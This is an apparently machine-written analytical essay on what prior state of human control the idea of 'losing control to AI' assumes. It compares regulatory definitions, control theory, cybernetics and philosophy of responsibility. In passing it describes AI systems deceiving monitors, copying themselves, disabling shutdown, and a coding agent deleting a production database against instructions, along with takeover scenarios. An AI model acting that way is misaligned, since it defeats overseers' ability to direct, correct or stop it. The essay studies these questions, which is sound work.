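# What baseline of human control does the idea of losing control to AI assume?

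## What people mean by losing control to AI

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is the prospect that AI systems come to act in ways that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. Researchers apply the phrase to events as small as a coding assistant deleting a database against its instructions and as large as human extinction. It has also appeared in regulation since 2025. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists it among the risks developers must assess, a California statute requires companies to report some instances of it, and a bill in the United States Senate would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely it is.

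A warning about losing control to AI assumes a baseline, a state in which someone controls something, against which a later state counts as a loss. The baseline can be in the past, as when a government loses control of a province it used to govern. But people can also measure a loss against the control they would have had without AI, could have had, or ought to have. Some critics argue that the warning has no baseline because nobody has ever controlled the course of technology. How far this objection applies depends on whose control the warning concerns and what they controlled. The official definitions disagree on both points more than their similar wording suggests.

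All of them use two technical terms, "AI agent" and "misaligned". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines an AI agent as a system that carries out complex tasks in pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight. It uses tools and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents. A system is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Depending on the context, these may belong to the developer, the user, a community or society at large.

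An AI system can be misaligned without malice or an ordinary programming error. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A misaligned system may still be controllable. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system which robustly pursues its developers' aims stays controllable, and that strong enough safety measures might keep control of one that does not.

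### The official definitions

Bengio and colleagues give the most widely used definition. In their main text, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control", and that regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary keeps an older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the year before. The two definitions differ slightly. If a government could stop a runaway system by switching off a continent's data centres for a month, the case would easily fit the main text, but whether it fit the glossary would depend on what counts as a clear path. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for responding to such incidents on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

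The European Union's definition of loss of control is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes it in full. The definition covers the danger that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists possible sources such as misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

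According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of large "frontier" models to report certain "critical safety incidents" to state agencies. An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as one of these incidents. The item does not define "control".

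The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines loss of control more broadly. Its definition, reproduced by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, covers scenarios in which an AI system acts against its instructions or programming, breaks the rules of its designers or operators, alters safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

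Two international groups of scientists stay closer to the Safety Report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes advanced AI systems that come to operate "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". The International Dialogues on AI Safety's 2025 Shanghai statement, which Stix and colleagues also quote, describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, "posing catastrophic and existential risks", but omits the condition about regaining control.

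| Document | Who loses control | Over what | Earlier state assumed | Can control return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Somebody, unnamed, had the systems under control | Only at extreme cost, or never |
| EU code, Samwald and colleagues | "Humans", with no further detail | A model | People could reliably direct, modify and shut down the model | Left open |
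| California SB 53 | Unstated; the duty to report falls on the developer | A frontier model | Unstated; presumably the developer's control before the incident | Left open |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers and operators | An AI system | A standard: the instructions, rules, scope and goals that people set | Left open |
| Singapore Consensus 2026, Casper and Mindermann | Humans | Advanced AI systems | Humans had the systems under control | No clear path |
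| International Dialogues on AI Safety 2025 | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Somebody, unnamed, had the systems under control | Unstated; the risks are catastrophic and existential |

The baselines in the fourth column are inferred, because none of the six documents describes its own. In the Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the Shanghai statement, systems "come to" operate outside control, which implies that they once operated under it. The EU code and SB 53 imply earlier control through the idea of loss, since people can lose only what they had. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) is an exception among writings on the subject. It treats control as lost when the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to "a previous safe state".

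The Hawley–Blumenthal bill instead uses a specification as its baseline, so a system could count as out of control from the moment it exists, even if no one ever controlled it. The bill's threshold is also very low. On a plain reading, only the last item in the list requires harm, and a chatbot that breaks one of its operator's rules would qualify. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company could lose control of a model altogether and have nothing to report under this heading until someone is hurt. The two approaches reflect a disagreement about whether losing control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues describe the common view that it creates a hazard which may lead to harm, and a minority view that it is a harm whatever follows.

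It also matters whether a definition refers to control by anyone, by humans or by the developer. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and ran it competently for its own purposes, the developer would have lost control. But someone would still control the model, so the theft would not count as loss of control under the Safety Report's wording. California's lawmakers evidently saw the difference, since they made theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) a separate item in the list of incidents. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's viewpoint, as happening when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

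For a helpful AI agent, the baseline is already less than full human control. Uuk and colleagues use a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that runs from a machine that follows orders to the letter, through machines that apply common sense or model what the user probably wants, to one that acts on its own view of what people would approve of. Literal obedience is dangerous because orders are never complete. Each step away from it makes the system safer in that respect but gives its owner less control. A developer who ships a helpful agent has therefore given up some control on purpose, and any later loss starts from that reduced level.

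### A field without a common definition

Stix and colleagues looked for a definition that policymakers could act on and concluded that the literature has none. Authors disagree about how capable a system must be (smarter than people, or merely "sufficiently capable"), whether oversight is the same thing as control, and whether lost control can ever be regained. Even the two definitions with the broadest consultation behind them, the EU code's and the Safety Report's, lead to different conclusions about whether loss of control has already happened. An AI coding system recently wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the EU wording, because the users could not reliably direct the system, but plainly not under the Safety Report's, because people regained control without difficulty.

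After failing to find a definition, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and collected the passages that explain in causal detail how an AI system might bring about some outcome. They checked these passages against four of the existing definitions, which left 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the cost of the damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction; the others involve engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure, war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation.

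From these they derived three degrees of loss. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* covers permanent outcomes of the greatest possible severity, such as extinction. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security.

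The scheme is useful for distinguishing a nuisance from a disaster, but its evidence is thin. Stix and colleagues describe two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Lacking separate data, they used the same dollar estimate for both, so every scenario falls on the chart's diagonal and readers can't distinguish a short, terrible event from a long, mild one. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, far above the threshold, so none of them falls under Deviation, the category for incidents like the wiped database. The need for a dollar estimate also affected which scenarios were included. They acknowledge that extinction is easy to price, but they left human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature.

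Stix and colleagues also looked at how older industries use "loss of control" and found many meanings, often several within one industry. A nuclear engineer may mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. In aviation, the phrase can mean that a remote pilot is unable to command a drone or that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path. They judged this usage too varied to borrow.

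An aircraft's flight path has a recorded baseline. The crew has a route before take-off, the instruments show where the aircraft is, and an investigator can later establish when it left its route. Engineers can approximate this for a single AI system. Barrett and colleagues adapt a method from safety engineering in which people first write down the constraints within which a system must stay, and control has failed once the system operates outside them. Such constraints can be written down for their worked example, an AI that monitors chat messages for an intelligence agency, but no one has written them down for humanity as a whole.

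### Active and passive loss

Most people who hear of machines taking control picture a machine that resists. This is called active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, for example by deceiving the people who monitor them, copying themselves elsewhere or disabling a shutdown mechanism. Someone may have designed or instructed them to do so, but the more common worry is that they do it because they are misaligned. Bengio and colleagues devote their chapter on loss of control to active cases, and Uuk and colleagues narrow the focus further, to active loss that no human intended.

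Passive loss of control doesn't require an AI system to resist anything. In Uuk and colleagues' summary, people hand important decisions to AI because their competitors do, or because they trust the results, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee effectively in practice. Bengio and colleagues mention this in a footnote and treat part of it elsewhere, under human autonomy, where there is some experimental evidence for the first step. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Neither result comes close to a loss of control in the official sense, but they show how a person can keep the authority to overrule a machine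 while becoming less able and less inclined to do so.

Active and passive loss of control assume different baselines. Active loss requires that the controls once worked, so that the system complied when somebody gave an order or pressed a switch. Passive loss requires that people were really making the decisions, which is a stronger assumption about the past. If a bank's loan officers were already following a scoring formula that none of them understood, they lose little control when an AI system replaces it.

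Casper and Mindermann count both forms as loss of control. They add that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and point to existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Whoever releases such an agent gives up control willingly, so the loss falls on everyone else. Loss of control can also vary in speed. Barrett and colleagues contrast a decisive takeover with a slow accumulation. The best-known version of the slow kind is gradual disempowerment, in which human influence over economies, states and cultures declines as AI replaces people in them.

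### A system, a technology, a future

Nearly all the official definitions are about AI systems, but the fear that makes them matter is about something larger. Writers use the word "control" for at least three things. Control of a system is the ability of those who run a particular machine or AI system to direct, correct and stop it. Steering of technology is a society's ability to decide which technologies to develop and how to use them. Control of the future is the ability of humanity, or some part of it, to choose the long-run course of civilisation.

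A society can have one of these kinds of control without the others. The Soviet state decided whether and where to build nuclear reactors, but it lost control of one at Chernobyl. A company might keep tight control of all its AI systems while the public has no say in whether it builds them. Losing control of a system also doesn't necessarily mean losing control of the future. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that even an irreversible loss of control over some general-purpose AI systems is "not necessarily catastrophic".

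Writers can pass from one sense of losing control to another without noticing. Stix and colleagues begin with people who cannot reliably direct a model, as in their example of the wiped database. Here a user holds control over a piece of software, and the baseline is that the software follows the user's instructions. At the top of the same chart they put "existential catastrophe", where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". Now humanity holds the control, and the future is what it controls. The chart joins the two with a scale of dollars, as though a large enough failure to direct a model became a failure to direct the future. Extinction would certainly end whatever control humanity has over its future, but the scale cannot show how much control that is, and Stix and colleagues do not argue the point. They hardly need to, because their purpose is to prepare governments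 for disasters, and extinction is just as bad for a species that never controlled its future. But anyone who claims that humanity will *lose* control of its future does need to argue that it has some to lose.

Other accounts explicitly change what humans might lose control of. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for example, shifts the focus from control of AI to control of the human systems that survival and flourishing depend on.

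Worry about losing control to machines has always mixed concern for the future of the species with concern about controlling a single machine. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a whole people has destroyed its machines for fear that they would one day rule. These people firmly control their technology, and as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* records, the machines in the book never take control. Alan Turing cited the novel in a piece published after his death, which was also about the future of the species and in which he expected machines to take over at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was concerned with the single machine. In 1960 he warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good joined the two concerns.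 He wrote that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

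## What it takes to be in control

The strictest definition of control comes from control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and industrial plants. A system is controllable if an operator can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time. Other fields use looser definitions that each drop part of this requirement. Two cases help test these definitions: a driver with a car, and a central bank whose government has told it to hold inflation at 2% a year. Nearly everyone would agree that the driver is in control, but many people would hesitate to say the same of the bank.

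### From any state to any other

The engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out the standard test for controllability in linear systems around 1960. The state of such a system is a list of *n* numbers, *x*, that changes at the rate *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the operator's inputs, the matrix *A* describes how the system moves by itself, and the matrix *B* describes how the inputs push it. The inputs directly push the state only in the directions given by the columns of *B*. The system's own motion then carries each push into further directions, given by the columns of *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*. The system is controllable exactly when all these columns together contain *n* independent directions, so a few inputs can be enough to control many quantities.

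The same is true of a car, although its equations are not linear. Three numbers describe its placement on a flat surface, two for its position and one for the direction it faces. The driver has only the steering wheel and the pedals, and none of them moves the car directly sideways. But the driver can still get it sideways into a parking space by moving forwards and backwards at an angle. With enough room, the driver can bring the car to any position, facing any direction.

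The central bank's main instrument is a short-term interest rate. In a simple enough model of the economy, this one instrument could bring inflation and unemployment to any pair of values at some moment. That makes the model controllable, since controllability only requires that any state can be reached, but the bank generally couldn't keep both at those values. The economist Jan Tinbergen argued in the 1950s that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets, so a bank with one interest rate can more reliably meet one target than two.

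No society meets this standard, because one unreachable state is enough to fail the test and no government can bring back the people who died in its last war. The standard would prove right critics such as the computer scientist Edward Lee, who holds that people never had control of technology. It would also mean that nobody has ever controlled a car, since no driver can steer a wrecked car back to the state it was in before the crash. Engineers avoid this problem by applying the test to a few variables over a limited range. Anyone who wants to use the test as a baseline for humanity would first have to say which variables it covers.

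### Disturbances, responses and feedback

Controllability also leaves out whatever the operator did not choose, such as gusts of wind or oil shortages. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby includes these disturbances by treating control as a game played on a table. The disturbance fixes a row, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome.

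| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator that needs outcome *a* can answer 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could also get *b* or *c* every time, and Ashby calls this complete control of the outcome. In a less favourable table, the regulator can always get *a* but never *c*, so whether it has control depends on the target.

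One of Ashby's examples is a skidding car. The tail can slide left or right, and the driver can correct either skid because the wheel turns both ways. If the wheel turned only one way, the driver could correct skids in only one direction.

Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises the point. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose that 12 kinds of disturbance can occur, that the regulator has 4 responses, and that under any one response each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Each response can then produce a given outcome against at most one disturbance, so four responses can produce it against at most four. Dealing with all 12 disturbances therefore leaves at least 12/4 = 3 different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need at least 12 responses. Even then it might fail, because the law gives only the minimum number of outcomes.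 The actual number can be higher, depending on which outcome each combination of disturbance and response produces.

Ashby usually measures variety as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction. The variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. In this example the minimum is log₂ 12 − log₂ 4, or about 1.58 bits, which again corresponds to three outcomes.

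The condition about different outcomes matters because the world often absorbs disturbances without help. A car's suspension absorbs hundreds of small bumps while the driver holds the wheel still. If each response led to the same outcome against three different disturbances, the minimum in the example would fall from three outcomes to one. Ashby corrects his formula for such cases, but people who quote the law often forget the correction. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that the popular version, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is not true in general. A controller also needs fewer responses if it accepts more than one outcome. A central bank that is allowed to let inflation vary between 1% and 3% has an easier job than one that must hit 2.0% every month.

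Since the law is a theorem about counting, no invention can overturn it. Applying it to a society is much less certain, because nobody has a list of the disturbances a society faces. Ashby still applied it to Hitler's control over Germany, which people commonly called total. He wrote that this control amounted to just "1 man-power" as far as regulation was concerned, and left the claim to be tested later. Taken literally, the figure covers only what one man could regulate by himself. Ashby then separated the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, which obeys. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control of the outcome without dealing with any disturbances. A dictator's control would then depend on how capable and obedient the officials are.

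In the game, the regulator sees the disturbance before it has to respond, as a driver sees a bend in the road. A thermostat gets no such warning. In Ashby's example, someone is about to put a cold flask into a heated water bath. The thermostat can't react to the person approaching, so it switches the heater on only after the water has begun to cool. This is control by feedback, in which the regulator measures the result, compares it with the target, acts on the difference and measures again. Feedback can't be perfect, because the regulator detects disturbances only through the errors they cause. The better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it gets. Feedback still works well in practice because small errors provide the information needed to prevent large ones.

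A central bank relies partly on feedback, raising its interest rate after inflation has gone up. But a rate change takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices, so the bank also tries to forecast disturbances. A driver's feedback loop is far quicker, and the driver can usually see more clearly what is coming. When heavy rain makes it hard to see through the windscreen (another of Ashby's examples), the driver's position is closer to the bank's. On Ashby's account, both the driver and the bank regulate something, but the bank does it less well.

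### Setting goals and achieving them

Ashby assumes throughout his book that somebody has already settled the goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell) treats choosing the goal as part of control. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states.

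Each qualification rules something out. Nobody can be in control of travelling faster than light, because the goal isn't attainable. A lottery winner didn't control the draw, because nobody can reliably win without cheating. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, though it is reliable, because the sun will rise whatever people do. Chin and colleagues set no general threshold for "plausible" or "reliable". Landing on the moon, for example, only became a plausible goal by the middle of the twentieth century. An engineer may want equipment to work 95% of the time, while a traveller may only want to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

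They call whoever sets the goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve it a system. An entity can be a person, a company, a country or a loose community of researchers, and they would count an AI system as one if its behaviour were sufficiently goal-directed. The driver is an entity, and the driver's system includes the car and the driver's eyes and hands. A country can be an entity and a system at once. The United States set the goal of putting a man on the moon and pursued it through the Apollo programme, which at its height needed up to 400,000 workers.

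An entity is in control if it meets four conditions. It can set goals and reset them when they fail. Its system has a working control loop that senses, decides and intervenes. The system has requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces. The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. The driver and the central bank meet these conditions to different degrees.

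| Condition | The driver | The central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Chooses a destination, and another if the road is closed | Takes its inflation target from the government, but chooses the interest rates meant to achieve it |
| A working control loop | Watches the road and corrects the steering from moment to moment | Studies prices and forecasts, sets a rate every few weeks, then waits a year or more for the full effect |
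| Requisite variety | Steering and brakes cope with most of what happens on a road, though not with black ice | An interest rate and a few other tools must cope with wars, oil shortages and bank failures |
| Aligned goals | The car has no goals of its own, though a passenger might grab the wheel | Firms, lenders and unions pursue their own profits and wages |

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (its effective variety), and they apply Ashby's law to effective variety. If a central bank could end inflation by raising its interest rate to 20%, but never would because of the bankruptcies, that response isn't part of its effective variety. Variety and alignment can also conflict. In their example of a delivery company, drivers with more discretion deal better with blocked roads but can also more easily pursue aims that the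 company doesn't share.

The company and its drivers also show that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. A driver decides how to drive and unload the truck, while the company decides which parcels go where and influences its drivers through schedules and bonuses. If a truck skids off the road, its driver has lost control of it, but the company may still get the parcels delivered by sending another truck. The central bank controls overnight interest rates almost exactly, inflation much more loosely, and the economy's long-run growth hardly at all.

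Who has control matters as much as how much control they have. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, a 2019 essay, contrasts the engineer's question of whether a machine does what its designer intended with the social question of whether it meets the needs of everyone it affects. The essay retells the story of Jessica, an imaginary teenager who can't afford to replace an old laptop and barely understands how to use it. After attackers break in, they, not Jessica, control the laptop, and it silently records her through its camera, microphone and keyboard.

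On this account no control is absolute. Goals can fail, loops can break down, no system has a response to everything, and an entity that works through other people leaves some power with them. So although people never had perfect control of technology, they may still have had some. But the size of a loss is hard to state, because it is a change from one imperfect state of control to another.

One weakness of the definition as a measure of such a loss is that an entity can meet it by wanting less. Chin and colleagues count an entity as being in control, without further qualification, if it sets only plausible goals and sets up systems that can reliably achieve them. A prisoner who wanted only what the guards allowed would qualify. Chin and colleagues partly address this by treating an inability to set goals in some area of life as a partial loss of control. They also say that an entity has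 control of a particular goal if a system that can reliably achieve that goal is available to it. This narrower definition is the better baseline because the goal stays the same before and after the supposed loss.

The other weakness affects large groups. Chin and colleagues accept goals that nobody has stated, if an observer can infer them from behaviour. In their example, mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering mathematical truths. By this method, an observer could infer that industrial countries have the goal of warming the planet, because their behaviour has consistently warmed it. A sensible observer would say the goal was cheap energy, but the definition gives little help in choosing between the two. The 2019 essay also quotes the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who wrote in 1973 that a pluralistic society has "nothing like the undisputable public good".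 Setting a goal is easy for a driver, but it may be the hardest condition for humanity to meet.

### Disturbing a society without controlling it

Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec (2025) deny that anyone can control a society. According to a reply by Chin and colleagues, they build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and treat social systems as autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce themselves. Courts, for example, make new law out of existing law, much as a living cell makes its own parts. Such a system responds to outside events only according to its own logic, so outsiders can "perturb" it but never instruct it. They say politics behaves more like a turbulent ecology than a machine, and they consider it a fantasy that anyone manages it from outside. Instead of control, they recommend "attunement", which means intervening in ways that a system's own logic can take up. Watson's *Observing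 the Environment of Technology* (2025) extends the approach to technology as a whole, treating it as a self-referential system that creates and sustains its own structures.

This argument doesn't apply to the driver, because a car doesn't produce itself and goes where the driver steers it. It does apply to the central bank, which can make borrowing more expensive, but each firm decides by its own calculations whether to raise its prices, without instructions from the bank. Watson and Brezovec would presumably say that the bank perturbs the economy and hopes it responds as intended.

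Chin and colleagues reply that attunement closely resembles what they mean by control. Someone who practises it observes how a system operates, shapes the conditions around it and nudges it, much as a delivery company does when it offers its drivers a bonus. They see the dispute as partly one of emphasis, since Watson and Brezovec stress how little outsiders can achieve, while Chin and colleagues stress how much remains possible. They add that people who give up the word "control" can no longer distinguish situations where someone can effectively steer a system from those where nobody can.

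The theoretical gap is probably wider than this reply allows. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, argue that Ashby's framework and the theory of autopoiesis rest on different and often incompatible assumptions, so an account that borrows its control loop and its law of variety from Ashby can't simply absorb the other side. But the reply is convincing in the case of the bank. If inflation returns to its target more reliably with the bank's interventions than without them, the government has something to lose, whether people call it control or attunement. A general denial of control also makes it hard to describe the difference between a country with steady prices and one with hyperinflation. And if outsiders can only perturb a society, an AI system acting on one from outside couldn't take control of it either.

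The Internet Governance Project takes a position between the two, in an essay that dismisses the fear of AI escaping human control. At a basic level, people and machines control themselves when they sense their surroundings and adjust their behaviour to a purpose, as a driver does. Prices, laws and languages coordinate millions of people without anyone directing the whole, and the essay calls this a kind of human control too. Public policy intervenes in these arrangements to change their overall results. It works indirectly and is limited by imperfect knowledge, self-interest and dependence on political institutions, but it can serve as a high-level form of feedback. A central bank, for example, acts on a system of prices that it doesn't run.

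### Control and responsibility

Philosophers have mostly studied control by asking what kind of control people need over their actions to be morally responsible for them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) distinguish guidance control from regulative control, and one of their examples is Sally, who is driving a driving school's car with dual controls. She turns right because she wants to. If she had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right. Sally has guidance control because the turn came from her own decision, but she lacks regulative control, which is the power to make the car go somewhere else.

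*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two requirements for guidance control. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons over a broad enough range of circumstances, and it must be the person's own. A severe agoraphobic who can't go into the street to help someone, despite seeing every reason to do so, fails the first requirement. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well but fails the second, because the process isn't their own.

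A central bank would be in Sally's position if a finance minister stood ready to overrule every decision except the one the bank was going to make anyway. The bank would set the interest rate by its own judgement but could not set a different one. Similarly, people might govern themselves as before while an AI system could block any choice that conflicted with its aims but so far had never had to. These people would still have guidance control of their affairs. Someone who says these people have lost control of their future must therefore mean regulative control, and must then show that people had it before.

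Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control to machines that act for people. They want to explain "meaningful human control", which campaigners and governments demanded in the debate over autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has a causal effect but controls very little.

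They propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing. A system tracks if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This depends on how it would behave if the reasons or the facts were different. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A self-driving car could likewise have a perfect record on quiet roads but fail to track because it responds to the wrong features of the street.

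Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. With machines, one person may understand the system while another accepts responsibility for it. The programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone meant well.

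These conditions can be met even when the person is far removed from the result. A car that can't cope safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if the authorities gave it a separate lane. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio work out what tracking would require of cars with an autopilot mode, and compare it with traffic psychologists' notion of driver control. Meaningful control also doesn't have to serve good ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control of it, which is part of why the commander is guilty.

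Suppose a central bank hit its 2% inflation target every year by following a formula that nobody could explain. Ashby would call this successful regulation, and by Chin and colleagues' definition the government that set the target would have control of inflation. The arrangement would fail the tracing condition, because no one would understand the system well enough to answer for it. It might also fail the tracking condition, if the formula led the bank to keep raising rates during a banking collapse when everyone had good reason to stop. A committee that understood its decisions and answered for them could meet both conditions even if it missed the target for two years. So people could be losing control of the economy in one of these senses but not the other.

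### Control through others

All these accounts allow control through intermediaries, which is almost the only kind a society has. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2020) argues that delegation involves a paradox, in which more control in some areas tends to come with less in others. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with knowledge workers, who often solve a complex problem better if their managers leave them room to think. A manager who directs every step may lose control of whether the problem gets solved. Similarly, the shepherd in their other example moves a whole flock with a dog's help, without directly controlling each sheep at every moment.

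Governments make the same trade deliberately when they set up independent central banks. A politician who sets interest rates directly is tempted to cut them before an election, and firms and workers who expect this will raise prices and wages in advance. By handing the decision to an independent bank, a government gives up control of interest rates in the hope of gaining more control of inflation. A driver does something similar by taking a taxi, choosing the destination but leaving the steering to someone who knows the roads.

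Sven Nyholm (2022), in Chin and colleagues' summary, describes control as having several dimensions. It can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile. He also questions whether more control is always better. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, and some forms of control over AI systems might be objectionable too. Daniela Vacek (2023) answered that limited but considerable control over AI is still desirable.

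Whether delegation has become a loss of control depends on robustness. A taxi passenger who can tell the driver to stop, and expects the driver to obey, still has control of the journey. If the doors are locked and the driver goes to the right address only because it is on the way home, the passenger still gets there but has no control of the journey. A government that has delegated interest rates to a central bank can normally take them back by changing the law. If it could no longer do so, or if nobody outside the bank still knew how to set a rate, it would have lost control of monetary policy even if the bank kept meeting its target.

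## The argument that humanity never had control to lose

A government that can no longer take back its power over interest rates has lost something it once had. Some critics of the warning about AI say that humanity never had any comparable power over technology or over its own history. Their argument has three steps:

1. People can lose only what they had.
2. Nobody has ever controlled the course of technology or history.
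3. So AI can't make humanity lose control of that course.

The argument is about steering technology and controlling the future, not about controlling a particular AI system. Even if nobody chose the Industrial Revolution, the users of a coding agent can direct it, and they lose that control if it starts ignoring them. A commenter on the forum post *there is no red line* makes a similar distinction. The commenter asks whether humanity ever had control, since people first struggled against drought and disease, then farmed under bullies who offered protection from raiders, and now spend their freedom clicking on screens. But the commenter calls this an entirely different concern from an AI taking over.

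### Garfinkel, Lee and Hanson

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues from history. Over the past ten thousand years, farming replaced hunting and gathering, states grew more complex, slavery became common, disease spread, and divisions of rank and sex hardened. Nobody decided that any of this should happen. Garfinkel thinks nobody chose the modern world either, or really understood it as it came about.

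His explanation is that no generation gets to choose the future while competitive pressures are strong or societies drift at random. If a band of foragers had foreseen everything farming would lead to and refused to take it up, their neighbours could still have farmed, outnumbered them and taken their land. The foragers would have made a real decision, but it wouldn't have stopped farming from spreading.

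Garfinkel allows for exceptions, such as the early Christians, whose influence has lasted. A reader suggested vegetarianism as another, since it has for centuries been far more common in India than in southern China, where the climate and crops are fairly similar. This difference matters a good deal if factory farming is among the larger sources of suffering that people cause. Garfinkel accepted that cultural differences can be important and lasting. But he guessed that technology and economic change account for more than half the difference between an average society in 10,000 BC and one in AD 1000, because the available technology favours some kinds of society over others.

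Edward Lee draws his version of the argument from his experience as an engineer. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), he recalls that for most of his forty years of writing software he thought of his programs as purely his own creations. He now calls this attitude "digital creationism", the belief that every feature of a technology results from somebody's deliberate decision. He now thinks engineers only supply the mutations in an evolutionary process. The programming languages, libraries and search engines they use shape a program more than the engineers' own decisions do, and the program's success depends at least as much on the culture that receives it as on its design.

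Lee borrows an illustration from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that builders of fishing boats in Brittany copied existing boats. A badly made boat sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it, and the boats that stayed afloat became the models for new ones. Alain concluded that the sea shaped the boats. In Lee's account, Facebook changed its users, who then changed Facebook, and Lee suggests that teenagers may likewise have done more to shape it than software engineers did.

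Lee also asks who "we" are when people ask whether we are losing control. He finds it "patently absurd" to imagine 7.8 billion people, the world's population when he wrote, collectively controlling anything. He compares steering technology to driving on roads that change with every turn the driver takes. He answers no to the question in his title, because people never had control to lose.

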